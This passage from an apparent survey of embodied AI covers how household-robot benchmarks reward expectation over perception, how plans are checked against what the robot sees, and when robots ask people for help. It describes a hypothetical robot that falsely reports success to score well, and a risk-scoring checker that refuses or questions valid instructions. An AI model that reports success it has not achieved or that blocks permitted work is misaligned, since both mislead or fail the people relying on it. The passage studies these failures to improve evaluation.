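In AI2-THOR, a simulator of indoor scenes, 3D artists built 120 rooms by hand and arranged the contents sensibly. Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues (2022), in *ProcTHOR*, used software to furnish whole houses by rule, which let them generate 10,000 houses in an hour. The rules work as follows:

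1. Each kind of object has a weight from 0 to 3 for each type of room. A fridge has 0 for bathrooms, so it never appears there, and a bed has 3 for bedrooms, so it nearly always does.
2. Each kind also has permitted positions. A fridge may stand in a corner or against a wall, but not in the middle of a room.
3. Some objects come in groups, such as a dining table with four chairs.
4. For small objects, the software counts how often each kind appears on each kind of surface in the hand-built rooms. Suppose 30 of 100 countertops there have a mug. The software adds 0.2 for countertops and a random amount between −0.3 and 0.1 for the house, so a new countertop gets a mug with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6.
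5. A final check discards any house with a room that the robot can't reach.

The generated houses therefore reflect the artists' sense of where things belong. Deitke and colleagues wanted this because they expected robots to learn faster in typical houses. If a toilet could be anywhere, it would be much harder to find and episodes would be longer. That reason applies to training, but the 1,000 test houses follow the same rules. *MolmoSpaces* (2026), a newer and larger collection of simulated scenes, still uses these rules. It matches each new kind of object to the most similar AI2-THOR kind and reuses that kind's placement options.

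HM3D consists of scans of 1,000 real buildings, so its layouts are as typical as those buildings. The scanned objects can't be moved, which makes it hard to create an unusual version of the same home.

LIBERO, the set of tabletop tasks from Section 6, is the most predictable of the four. Its tests repeat the training tasks with the same instructions, objects, surroundings and goals, with only slight changes to the starting positions. A robot can score better by learning where a bowl sits on one simulated table, which will not help it in a real house the way knowing that fridges stand in kitchens would.

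### How a test rewards expectation

Typical placement and tasks that are always possible are two of four features that favour a robot with strong expectations. In the object search test from *TIDEE* (2022), for example, the robot searches only for kinds of object that exist in the room, and these are in their default places.

Planning tests often give the planner a complete and correct list of objects, because the simulator has a record of everything in the scene. If the task is possible, every object it needs is on that list, so a planner that names a task's usual objects by default will rarely name an absent one. This fits GPT-4o's results in Section 2, where it rarely named absent objects until the scene no longer matched the task.

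The last feature is a score that counts only successes, so a false report lowers it no more than an honest failure does, as in Section 5.

Suppose a test has 100 searches, and the target is in its typical room in 90 of them. Robot A always drives to the typical room, stops at the likeliest-looking object and reports success. Robot B searches the whole home and reports success only when it recognises the target, but it fails to recognise one target in ten.

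| | 90 typical searches | 10 unusual searches | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 90 found | 0 found | 90% |
| Robot B | 81 found | 9 found | 90% |

The two robots get the same overall score. A measure that also rewards short routes would favour robot A, which never makes a detour. Reporting the ten unusual searches separately would show the difference without requiring any new scenes.

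### Moving the objects on the table

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, measured how much LIBERO scores depend on fixed layouts. They tested three VLAs, changing one aspect of the tasks at a time. Across the standard test suites, OpenVLA succeeded in 93% to 99% of runs, π0 in 82% to 98%, and π0.5 in 93% to 98%. When the objects were in new positions, OpenVLA never succeeded, π0 almost never did, and π0.5 succeeded in 8% to 38% of runs.

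New colours, textures or sizes made little difference in most suites. New surroundings had uneven effects, with OpenVLA still scoring 98% in the Goal suite but 0% in the Object suite.

In the Spatial suite, π0.5 averaged 20% with moved objects, but its success varied widely by task. It succeeded in 98% and 90% of runs on two tasks and in at most 12% on each of the other eight. The new layouts for those two tasks may have happened to suit a movement the model had already learned.

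The team also tried removing the target in a task where the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. With the bottle gone, the arm still reached for its usual place and grasped at the air. With a can of alphabet soup there instead, it picked up the soup. Zhou and colleagues describe these as observations from one task and don't give a rate. These observations are still better evidence of an imagined object than the ConflictVLA-Bench results in Section 6, where the familiar object stayed on the table and could attract the arm.

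The paper's success rates of 0% or 1% when the task itself changed were partly the result of a software error. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) explains that the released code took the instruction from a file's name, so the policy received the old instruction while the scoring program checked for the new task. The code handled reworded instructions the same way, so that part of the benchmark repeated the standard test.

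Chen and colleagues corrected the code and tested π0.5 and a newer policy, GR00T N1.7. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Suite | π0.5, standard | π0.5, positions swapped | π0.5, new task | GR00T, standard | GR00T, positions swapped | GR00T, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.4 | 46.6 | 53.0 | 93.6 | 1.2 | 51.4 |
| Object | 98.6 | 18.2 | 11.0 | 95.6 | 0.0 | 9.0 |
| Goal | 96.4 | 34.2 | 21.2 | 94.2 | 2.2 | 10.0 |
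| Long | 91.8 | 9.4 | 17.0 | 89.0 | 0.2 | 10.2 |

The corrected scores for new tasks are well above zero, but every score for swapped positions or a new task is at least 42 points below the standard score. Rewording the instruction lowered scores by less than five points in every suite. To check that the new tasks were possible, the team wrote a simple program that was given the true positions of the objects. It completed 90 of 100 runs on the Object suite's new tasks, where π0.5 scored 11%.

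People watched 381 runs of π0.5 in changed scenes or with changed instructions. The policy repeated the original task in 52% of them and did a different familiar task in 15%. In nine runs, the team put the wrong object in the target's usual place and then shifted it by 10 centimetres. The arm went to the object's new position all nine times. The policy seems to use the usual place to decide which object to pick up, and its camera to find exactly where that object is.

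Training on more varied layouts greatly reduces the problem. Chen and colleagues trained policies for a real robot arm on 400 demonstrations each and tested them with objects in new positions. A policy trained in one layout succeeded in 3 of 40 trials, while a policy whose demonstrations were spread over four layouts succeeded in 30 of 40.

Milder changes have smaller effects. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also alters LIBERO, varying conditions such as lighting and camera position as well as layout. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that LIBERO-Plus's layout changes lowered a new policy's success rate by 21.3 points, to 67.3%.

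### A policy trained without instructions

Removing the instruction from a trained policy, as Fang and colleagues did in Section 6, can cause failures simply because the empty input is unfamiliar. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training a policy on images alone. That policy succeeded in 44.6% of runs on 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a benchmark of simulated household manipulation, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of policy trained with instructions.

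The team repeated the experiment on LIBERO, with these results in per cent:

| Suite | Trained with instructions | Trained on images alone |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |

Lian and colleagues explain the difference with an inequality from information theory:

I(instruction; action | image) ≤ H(instruction | image)

The left side is how much the instruction can reveal about the right action once the policy has seen the image, and the right side is how uncertain the instruction still is at that point. If each scene has only one task, the image identifies the task and both sides are zero. In the Goal suite, where ten tasks share one scene, the uncertainty is log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits, and the policy trained on images alone could only guess the task.

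The small gap on RoboCasa shows that the score would barely change if the ordinary policy ignored its instructions. It doesn't prove that the policy did ignore them, just as a high blind score doesn't prove that a sighted model guessed.

Lian's team also trained both kinds of policy on recordings of real robots and tested them in SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks quite different from the recordings. The policy without instructions almost never succeeded, while the one with instructions succeeded in 55.2% of runs.

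### Unusual places in whole homes

*SEEK* (2024) tested a robot with objects in unusual places, which few navigation tests do. The robot has a floor plan and a small network, trained on GPT-4's estimates, that predicts how likely an object is to be in each room. In scanned homes with objects in their real places, it scored 0.84 on SPL (success weighted by path length) for movable objects such as towels. A robot that always visited the nearest unsearched room scored 0.65.

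The team then hid a single coffee mug in a simulated office, trying 18 places, from the kitchen to a storeroom for protective equipment. When the network gave the mug's room a probability below 0.5, the robot with the prior did worse on average than the one without, which scored about 0.25. In one run, the network gave the storeroom a probability of 0.05, and the robot found the mug there after 25 planning steps. As in the scissors example in Section 3, the wrong expectation only made the search longer.

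Other recent tests move objects without making the home unusual. *Lifelong small-object navigation in changing object layouts* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) added 82 small objects, such as toys and tools, to HM3D homes and moved some of them while the robot wasn't watching. The target had moved in 45% of the searches. Objects could move only to other plausible surfaces, and the rules excluded combinations such as food on a bed, so the test can show whether a robot relies on an outdated memory but not whether it relies too much on a typical layout.

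Kim and colleagues, whose planner in Section 1 started from GPT-4o's guesses, recognised that if they placed the objects, the layouts might favour their method. They therefore took the layouts from *Housekeep* (2022), a dataset for testing robots that tidy up. This prevented them from tailoring the homes to their planner, but common-sense guesses still had the advantage described in Section 1.

There is good evidence that VLAs fail when objects are moved on a table, but only limited evidence on how much worse robots navigate in unusual homes. SEEK's test covered one kind of object in one office, and the benchmark of household habits in Section 3 had no matching typical homes for comparison.

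### Using expectations is also a skill

Testing robots in typical homes is defensible because most real homes are typical too. A robot that looks for a towel in the bathroom first is behaving sensibly, and a test with objects scattered at random would penalise it. The prior raised SEEK's score by 0.19 for movable objects. If, for illustration, it lowered the score by 0.10 when an object was in an unusual place, it would still help on average as long as more than 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.19), or about 34%, of objects were where people expect them.

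This defence applies to the order in which a robot searches. It doesn't justify reporting a towel that the robot hasn't seen, as robot A would. It also doesn't apply to LIBERO, because its fixed positions are a feature of the benchmark and not of homes.

The typical homes in a test may also differ from real ones, especially when a model helped to design them. Miura compared the probabilities that two language models gave to written descriptions of real rooms and altered copies. For movable furniture, the models usually gave a higher probability to a copy with everything piled near the centre of the room than to the real layout. Huang, Zhou and colleagues used a vision-language model to find suitable surfaces for their objects, and their robot also uses such a model to choose which surfaces to inspect. If both models associate toys with the same surfaces, the robot will find toys more easily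 than it would in a real home.

### Tests that separate looking from guessing

The simplest improvement is the matched comparison from Section 3, which puts the same object in usual and unusual places and scores each separately. Robot A would score 100% in usual places and 0% in unusual ones, and robot B would score 90% in both. *ECHO*, the Section 3 dataset that grades destinations, comes close to this. About 36% of its destinations are typical, so a robot that always chose the most common place could score only about 36%, compared with 90% in the invented test.

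Manipulation tests can change the instruction while keeping the scene the same. For these tests, Fang and colleagues use a second score that records whether the gripper touched the object named in the instruction, even if it then dropped it. This score separates choosing the wrong object from grasping the right one badly.

Chen and colleagues recommend separating changes that require a different action, such as swapping two objects, from changes that don't, such as rewording the instruction, because a single average hides the difference. In their results, π0.5 averages about 59% over four kinds of change, but a policy that always repeated its training movements perfectly would average about 50%, with 100% on reworded instructions and recoloured objects and 0% on the other two.

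The robot must also be able to see what has changed in an altered scene. The team mirrored the table from front to back in some of its training scenes, which changed the correct movement but left the main objects in nearly the same parts of the image. After training on these scenes, the policy's success on ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%. A robot that looks carefully would fail a test with the same flaw, just as one that guesses would. A program with access to the true positions can confirm that the altered task is possible, but not that the camera shows enough to solve it.

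Tests should also include tasks that are impossible because an object is missing, each matched with a possible version, as in VLN-NF and ConflictVLA-Bench.

Finally, a test can penalise false reports. Suppose that a correct report earns 1 point, an honest "not found" earns 0 and a false report costs c points. If the robot thinks an object has probability p of being the target, reporting it earns on average:

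p − c × (1 − p)

This is positive only if p is greater than c / (1 + c). With no penalty, the robot should report any candidate, however unlikely. With a penalty of 1 point, it should report only candidates with more than a 50% chance of being right, and with a penalty of 3, only those above 75%. In the invented test, a 1-point penalty separates the two robots without moving any objects. Robot A's score drops from 90 to 80 because it makes ten false reports, while robot B's stays at 90.

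Searches for missing objects need a different scoring rule. A correct "not found" should earn a point, but only if the robot searched first, as VLN-NF requires.

Penalties also increase the effect of labelling errors on scores. A robot that correctly stops at an unlabelled television currently loses one point it should have earned. With a 1-point penalty, it would lose two. Test designers would therefore need to check the labels by hand, as in Section 5, before adding penalties.

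## Checking a plan's objects against perception before acting

A robot in a real home isn't given a list of objects, as it can be in a simulator, but it can compare the plan with its own observations before its arm moves. If the plan uses a dishwasher the robot has never detected, the check should stop the plan or add a step to look for one.

### The steps of a check

Suppose someone asks a robot to heat some soup, and the planner writes three steps: pick up the soup, put it in the microwave and switch the microwave on. A full check would go like this:

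1. The software lists what the plan relies on, which is two objects (the soup and the microwave) and some states, such as an open microwave door.
2. It looks for each object in the robot's inventory or runs a detector on a new photograph.
3. Before each action, it tests the preconditions, which are the things that must be true for the action to work. The robot can't put soup into a closed microwave.
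4. The robot carries out the action.
5. It looks again and compares the result with what the plan expected.
6. If a test fails, the planner revises the plan, or the robot reports that it can't do the task.

If the software finds no soup in step 2, the planner should add a search before the robot refuses, since the soup may be out of view. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) prompts a model to reject a plan to pick up a milk carton when the image shows nothing shaped like one. That rule works on a table where everything is in view, but in a kitchen it could reject a sensible plan to open the fridge and take out the milk.

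A VLM often does the testing in steps 3 and 5. In *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026), the system prompts a VLM with five wordings of the same question, such as whether a cup is on the table, and takes the majority answer. If the answers mostly agree, it also checks whether the view is good enough, and looks for a better viewpoint if not. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong only about 6% of the time. But all five answers come from the same model and photograph, so a model biased toward finding a cup there can get all five wrong.

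For step 5, *TrySee* (2026) gives the model images from just before and after the robot carries out the plan. The model describes the images, then states whether the robot achieved the goal.

### Feasibility scores and assertions

In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), Ahn, Brohan and colleagues presented SayCan, an early system that let the camera image influence the choice of each step. SayCan chooses from a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the apple". A language model estimates how likely each skill is to be a useful next step, and a second trained model estimates how likely the robot is to complete it from its current position. SayCan multiplies the two and picks the skill with the highest result:

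score = P(skill is useful, given the instruction) × P(skill succeeds, given the current state)

Suppose someone asks for an apple and none is in view. The language model might give "pick up the apple" 0.6 and "find an apple" 0.3, while the feasibility model gives them 0.05 and 0.8. Multiplying these values gives scores of 0.03 and 0.24, so the robot goes to look for an apple.

The team tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. Human raters judged 84% of its plans correct, compared with 67% without the feasibility scores, and the robot completed 74% of the tasks. The scores helped most with the 11 instructions that tested whether the system accounted for the current state of the room and robot, raising correct plans from 18% to 64%.

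The feasibility scores also caused 35% of SayCan's errors. Because SayCan always picks the skill with the highest score, however low, it has the same weakness as a map that always returns a match. If there is no apple in the kitchen, the robot has no skill for reporting that.

*ProgPrompt* lists the available objects in the prompt and has the model write the plan as a program with assertions, which are conditions that must hold before the program continues. For example, the program checks that the robot is close to the salmon before trying to grab it. If the robot is not close, the program runs a recovery step, "find the salmon". This step helps when the salmon is out of view but not when it is absent.

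In simulation with GPT-3, plans succeeded 34% of the time with assertions and recovery steps and 28% without them, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. The team left assertions out of its tests with a real robot arm because they couldn't reliably track the state of the scene. In one of those tests, the model put a soup can with the bottles it was sorting. A check for absent objects would not have caught this mistake, because the can was on the table.

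### Feedback after each step

*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia et al., 2022) extended SayCan by adding the result of a success check and a list of visible objects to the planner's prompt after each action. In an office kitchen, where people deliberately disrupted some of the runs, SayCan alone completed 30.8% of tasks. Adding the success check raised this to 48.7%, and adding the object list as well raised it to 60.4%. People supplied the object lists in these tests, so the results don't include detector errors.

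In a separate tabletop test with a real detector, a robot that listed the objects only once, at the start, completed 20% of its tasks, while one that made a new list and checked for success after every step completed 90%. Much of the gain came from objects that other objects had hidden at the start, which the single list missed. A new list can therefore add real objects to a plan as well as remove imagined ones.

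But the team found that some planners ignored the feedback in the prompt and still proposed actions with objects that were not in the scene.

Before the robot acts, *SayPlan* (Rana, Haviland and colleagues, 2023) simulates each plan on a scene graph, a map stored as linked records of floors, rooms, furniture and objects. If the plan takes a banana from a closed fridge, the simulator returns a message such as "cannot pick up banana", and GPT-4 rewrites the plan, up to five times. The table shows the percentage of plans that a robot could have carried out.

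| Method | Simple tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 writes the whole plan | 80.0 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4 with a separate route planner | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 with a route planner and the simulator | 100.0 | 86.6 |

The simulator eliminated the plans with missing or wrong actions, but the share of plans that named something not on the map fell only from 10% to 6.7%. These percentages fit a test of 30 plans, in which case two plans still couldn't run, both because they named imagined objects. The team expected further rounds of feedback to fix them, but small models in the experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues often kept a missing object even after a correction.

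A strict check can keep the robot from running such a plan even if the planner never fixes it. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) gives the example of a block-stacking task in which a program approves GPT-4's plan only if it follows the rules and reaches the goal, so the robot never runs the invalid plans GPT-4 writes. But as *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) points out, such a check covers only what the verifier can observe and express formally.

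SayPlan checks its plans in a simulator that relies on a prebuilt map. Its developers assumed that the map was complete and that nothing moved after they built it, so moved objects cause errors in the simulator, as they do in the searches in Section 4.

Newer systems update the map as the robot works. In an office test, *LookPlanGraph* (2025) had to help someone pack a backpack when none of the relevant items were on the map. The system inspected likely places, added the objects it detected and planned to pack a cup, a notebook and a mouse. A person carried out the actions and supplied the camera images, so the test covered planning and perception but not movement.

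*GraphThink* (2026) also updates its map and relies on failed actions or contradictory observations to reveal the remaining errors, so the robot may have to act on a wrong entry before detecting it.

### A second model as the checker

A second model can also review the plan, though some of these reviewers use only text. *VerifyLLM* (2025), for example, looks for missing, unnecessary and misordered steps but doesn't check whether the soup is there.

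Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) developed Guardian, a VLM with about 8 billion parameters that checks a plan against a photograph of the scene, then compares images from before and after each step. To train it, the team altered successful robot recordings to create failures, for example by changing an object in the plan or deleting a step. On plans for two real-robot test sets, Guardian judged 89% and 70% correctly, compared with 85% and 67% for GPT-4o.

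These scores may not carry over to absent objects. The program that created the wrong-object examples worked from a list of visible objects, so most of the errors probably involve the wrong item on the table rather than one that isn't there.

The team then added the checker to a real robot arm that put food in a box, arranged fruit on plates and stacked cups. If the checker found a problem, the robot replanned or repeated the step, up to three times. In half of the runs, a person moved objects or swapped in a wrong one while the robot worked. The table shows total successes across the three tasks, out of 60 runs per column.

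| Checker | Normal runs | Runs with interference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 9 |
| The original model, without failure training | 28 | 25 |
| Trained on failures, answers directly | 41 | 33 |
| Guardian (trained on failures, reasons first) | 44 | 38 |

The untrained checker made the robot less successful in normal runs but much more successful in runs with interference. Six fewer successes in 60 normal runs could be chance, but the number fell on all three tasks. The team attributes the drop to the untrained model's poor ability to tell success from failure. A poor checker mostly interrupts good work when little goes wrong, but it also catches many real errors when a lot goes wrong.

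A checker's approval can also be a poor predictor of success. The system in *Verify2Act* (2026) predicts the result of each candidate plan and has a critic accept or reject the prediction. With a weaker prediction model, 38% of plans failed to pass within the allowed number of attempts, and the robot ran them anyway. Those plans succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 59% for the plans the critic approved.

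### Scoring the risk of an instruction

Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak (2026), in *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning*, check the instruction before the robot makes a plan. A language model reads the instruction and a text summary of the robot's map and gives three scores from 0 to 1:

- The ambiguity score, a, is high if the instruction could refer to several things, such as "go to the chair" in a home with several chairs.
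- The hallucination score, h, is high if the instruction names something that isn't on the map, such as a piano.
- The conflict score, c, is high if the instruction contradicts the map, for example by mentioning a fridge in the bedroom.

The system combines them into an overall risk:

R = 0.30a + 0.40h + 0.30c

The robot acts if R is at most 0.30, asks for clarification if R is between 0.30 and 0.70, and rejects the instruction if R is above 0.70.

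The weighted sum fails when only one score is high. If someone asks for a piano and the home has none, the scores might be 0.9 for hallucination and 0 for the others. R is then 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the robot would ask for clarification, although no answer would make the task possible. Even a hallucination score of 1 would raise R only to 0.40, well below the rejection threshold.

The team therefore added hard limits that apply before the sum. The system rejects the instruction if h is above 0.80 or c is above 0.85, and asks for clarification if a is above 0.40. These limits catch the piano, but an instruction with a hallucination score of 0.7 and no other risk still passes, because its R is 0.28. The planner, which can look things up on the map, then has to catch the error.

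To test the system, the team wrote TRUST-NAV, a set of 206 instructions for a robot in a simulated apartment. The robot should carry out valid instructions, ask about ambiguous ones, and reject those that name a nonexistent object or conflict with the map. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions for each method. The last three methods used GPT-5.4 Mini.

| Method | One target (34) | Several targets (61) | Ambiguous (41) | Nonexistent object (40) | Conflict (30) | All (206) |
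|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the nearest matching object | 55.9 | 65.6 | 0.0 | 82.5 | 13.3 | 46.6 |
| Split the instruction by fixed rules | 85.3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 13.3 | 60.7 |
| Language model with the map in its prompt | 97.1 | 93.4 | 78.0 | 67.5 | 86.7 | 85.0 |
| Language model that looks things up on the map | 100.0 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 92.5 | 86.7 | 82.0 |
| Risk scores, then the look-up planner | 91.2 | 72.1 | 87.8 | 82.5 | 96.7 | 84.0 |

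The paper's abstract highlights the gains on ambiguous and conflicting instructions, where the risk scores did best. They did worse than the look-up planner on instructions involving nonexistent objects, rejecting 33 of 40 while the planner rejected 37. The simplest method, which uses no language model, also rejected 33, because it fails whenever it can't match a word in the instruction to a type of object on the map.

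Some of the seven errors with risk scores may have been harmless. The test counts it as wrong if the robot asks for clarification about a piano, even though the robot doesn't move.

The risk scores also made the robot more reluctant to act on valid instructions. It declined or questioned 20 of the 95, compared with 13 for the look-up planner and five for the model with the map in its prompt. For instructions with several targets, it produced exactly the right sequence 42.6% of the time, while the model with the map in its prompt did so 80.3% of the time.

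All of these results assume a correct map. Sobczak and colleagues tested in one apartment where nothing moved and object detection made no errors, and they list both as limitations. In a real home, where the map can go out of date, the same system would reject a request for a newly added piano and accept one for a lamp that had been thrown away.

### Checkers that share the planner's expectations

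A checker may do well on a set of test plans and still miss the planner's own mistakes. Suppose a checker catches 80% of the bad plans in a test, and the planner then writes ten plans that include absent objects. If the two models' errors were unrelated, about two of those plans would pass the check. But the planner probably included those objects because it predicted them with high confidence, as with the washing machine in a laundry task. A checker that makes the same predictions is more likely to miss them. If it misses 60% of them, six plans pass.

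This could make the results of tests like Guardian's too optimistic, because a program created the errors by altering correct plans. Pacaud and colleagues found that the mix of failure types in their data resembled the mix in real runs, but that doesn't show that the individual errors are as plausible as a planner's own.

There is little direct evidence on how much shared expectations matter. On TRUST-NAV, the same language model rejected 92.5% of requests for nonexistent objects when it could look things up and 67.5% when it had the whole map in its prompt. This suggests that how a model checks matters as well as what it expects. The apartment tests in Section 4 also suggest this, since a language model that could infer objects from captions rejected far fewer absent objects than a detector did.

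*Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) seems to show the opposite. In this study, language models criticized a list of household actions and revised it. Three of the four critics scored best on a measure combining missed errors and false alarms when the same model made the revisions.

However, people wrote the original action lists, so no critic was checking its own model's output. The critics also received no images, so they couldn't check whether an object was there. On a single pass, they flagged 68% to 80% of the errors. Of the actions they flagged, 85% to 100% were wrong, and the critic with no false alarms missed the most errors.

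The best protection is probably to give the checker evidence that the planner didn't use, such as a new photograph or a detector's output. The wording of the question may also matter, since asking a model to list what is on the table gives it less of a hint than asking whether soup is there.

### When a check is worth its false alarms

Suppose 10 of 100 plans name an absent object, and a checker misses 20% of these and wrongly rejects 5% of the good plans. On average, it rejects eight bad plans and 4.5 good ones, so about two in three of its rejections are right. If only one plan in 100 is bad, the same checker rejects an average of 0.8 bad plans and about five good ones, so only about one in seven of its rejections is right.

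Whether that is acceptable depends on the costs. Let p be the share of bad plans, d the share of them that the checker stops, and f the share of good plans that it wrongly stops. If running a bad plan costs H and stopping a good one costs C, the check is worthwhile when:

p × d × H > (1 − p) × f × C

If 10 plans in 100 are bad, the check is worthwhile when running a bad plan does more than about 0.6 times as much harm as stopping a good one. If only one in 100 is bad, running a bad plan must do more than about six times as much harm. Reaching for a missing mug may waste only a few seconds, so a check with these error rates could do more harm than good for that task. The check would be easier to justify before the robot turns on a stove or carries a knife.

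The TRUST-NAV results provide measured rates for the same calculation. In the table, an assumed 10 in 100 instructions name nonexistent objects, and the rest are valid. Questions about valid instructions count as wrong stops.

| Method | Bad instructions stopped | Good instructions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with the map in its prompt | 6.8 of 10 | 4.7 of 90 |
| Language model that looks things up on the map | 9.3 of 10 | 12.3 of 90 |
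| Risk scores, then the look-up planner | 8.3 of 10 | 18.9 of 90 |

The figures in the second column may be too high for a typical home, because most of the valid instructions in the test had several targets. The risk scores stopped only three of the 34 valid instructions with one target.

False alarms also add up over repeated checks, as they do over the camera frames in Section 5. If each check independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a good plan with ten checks has a 40% chance of at least one. Checks take time as well. Guardian takes 4.3 seconds when it reasons first, while a version that answers directly takes 0.7 seconds and is slightly less accurate.

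If the robot takes another photograph from a different position before it refuses a plan, a false alarm may delay it by only a few seconds, which makes the check worthwhile even when bad plans are rare.

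## Asking a person for help when the planner is uncertain

Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter. Another photograph won't show which one the person meant, so the robot has to guess or ask. A robot that asked about everything would be little help, so it needs a rule for when to ask.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presented KnowNo, a rule that lets a developer choose in advance how often the robot should get its tasks right. Much of the later research builds on KnowNo, which uses conformal prediction, the statistical method from Section 4.

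### How KnowNo decides

For each decision, KnowNo works as follows:

1. The planner receives a text description of the scene, the instruction and a few examples from other scenes. It writes four different next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The software gives the planner all five options and asks which is correct. It then reads the probability that the model gives to each letter.
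3. The software keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold. These options form the prediction set.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose. The person can describe a different step if "not listed" is in the set, or stop the robot if no option is right.

The software compares the probabilities of letters rather than whole sentences because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length. A wordy description of the right step could get a lower probability than a short description of the wrong one.

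The threshold comes from calibration scenarios in which a person has marked the correct option. For each one, the software calculates a nonconformity score, which is high when the model gave the correct option a low probability:

score = 1 − P(correct option)

With N scenarios and an allowed error rate ε, the threshold is a quantile of these scores:

q = the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ / N quantile

The software sorts the scores from lowest to highest and sets q to the score in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. An option stays in the prediction set if its probability is at least 1 − q.

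Suppose there are 19 scenarios and the allowed error rate is 15%. The position is 20 × 0.85 = 17, so q is the 17th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, options with a probability of 0.3 or more stay. For the microwave task, the model might give these probabilities:

| Option | Probability | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| A: put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.48 | Yes |
| B: put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.42 | Yes |
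| C: put the plate in the microwave | 0.05 | No |
| D: open the drawer | 0.03 | No |
| E: an option not listed here | 0.02 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the developer allowed a 30% error rate, q would be the 14th smallest score. If that score were 0.55, only options with a probability of at least 0.45 would remain, and the robot would use the plastic bowl without asking.

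### What the guarantee covers

Conformal prediction guarantees a minimum coverage, which is the share of cases in which the prediction set contains the correct option. In the example, that minimum is 85%. If a new scenario comes from the same source as the 19 calibration scenarios, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th when all 20 scores are sorted from smallest to largest. The set contains the correct option if the new score is among the 17 smallest, which has a probability of 17/20, or 85%.

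This argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. Ren and colleagues replaced their usual model, PaLM 2, with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E. KnowNo still met its target, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, up from 67%, so a worse model takes more of the person's time.

The 85% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. With 19 scenarios, the true coverage typically differs from the average by about 8 percentage points, and with 400 by about 2. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios and made the threshold slightly stricter to be 99% confident of reaching the target with their particular set.

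If each step of a five-step plan independently had 85% coverage, the correct option would be in every set only 44% of the time. The steps also aren't independent, because each action changes what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues therefore give each calibration plan one score, based on its hardest step. If the model gave the correct options in a three-step plan probabilities of 0.9, 0.35 and 0.8, the score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. They calculate the threshold from these scores and apply it at every step. If the correct option at a new plan's hardest step passes the threshold, the correct options at all the other steps pass too, so the guarantee covers the whole plan. Scoring plans by their hardest step makes the threshold looser, so the robot asks more questions on easy steps.

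The guarantee covers task completion only if the text description matches the scene, the robot can carry out the chosen step, the person answers correctly, and new tasks resemble the calibration tasks. The robot asks for help only when the model spreads its probability over several options, so it does not ask when the model is confident in a wrong option.

### What the questions bought

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on two real robots. One worked at an office kitchen counter with instructions that were often ambiguous or potentially unsafe. The other, an arm, sorted three toy food items according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which the planner knew. The table compares KnowNo with a simpler rule, which adds options in order of probability until their combined probability reaches a fixed level, and with a robot that never asks. The figures are percentages of trials.

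| Test | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87 | 76 | 67 |
| Kitchen | Simpler rule | 87 | 75 | 81 |
| Kitchen | No help | 62 | 51 | 0 |
| Sorting | KnowNo | 76 | 74 | 92 |
| Sorting | Simpler rule | 76 | 72 | 100 |
| Sorting | No help | 41 | 38 | 0 |

In the kitchen, asking for help raised task success by 25 percentage points. The robot made 67 requests per 100 tasks, or about 2.7 per extra success. In sorting, asking for help raised success by 36 points, and the robot asked at 58% of its steps. If each item took one step, that is about 1.7 requests per trial and nearly five per extra success.

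Many of the kitchen requests probably came when the robot's first choice was already right. The robot that never asked had the correct plan in 62% of trials, so its first choice was wrong in about 38%. KnowNo asked for help in 67%, so in at least 29% of trials it would have been right without asking. Some of those questions were still reasonable, because the robot had no other way to confirm that its guess matched what the person wanted.

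These rates probably overstate how often a household robot would need to ask, because the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous instructions. But the rates don't include the work of calibration. Labelling 400 scenarios took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step ones. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect calibration data from its user at home, so the user might have to do that work before the robot could rely on its threshold.

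### Fewer needless questions

The microwave question in the example is arguably unnecessary, because metal bowls don't belong in microwaves. Liang, Zhang and Fisac (*Introspective Planning*, 2024) tried to avoid such questions by having the model reason about the options before it assigns them probabilities.

The method starts with 400 tasks for which people have marked the valid options. A language model writes an explanation of why those options are valid, and the explanations are stored in a database. When a new instruction arrives, the system finds the three most similar tasks and adds their explanations to the prompt. The model then explains which of the new options are valid, and the system applies conformal prediction as in KnowNo.

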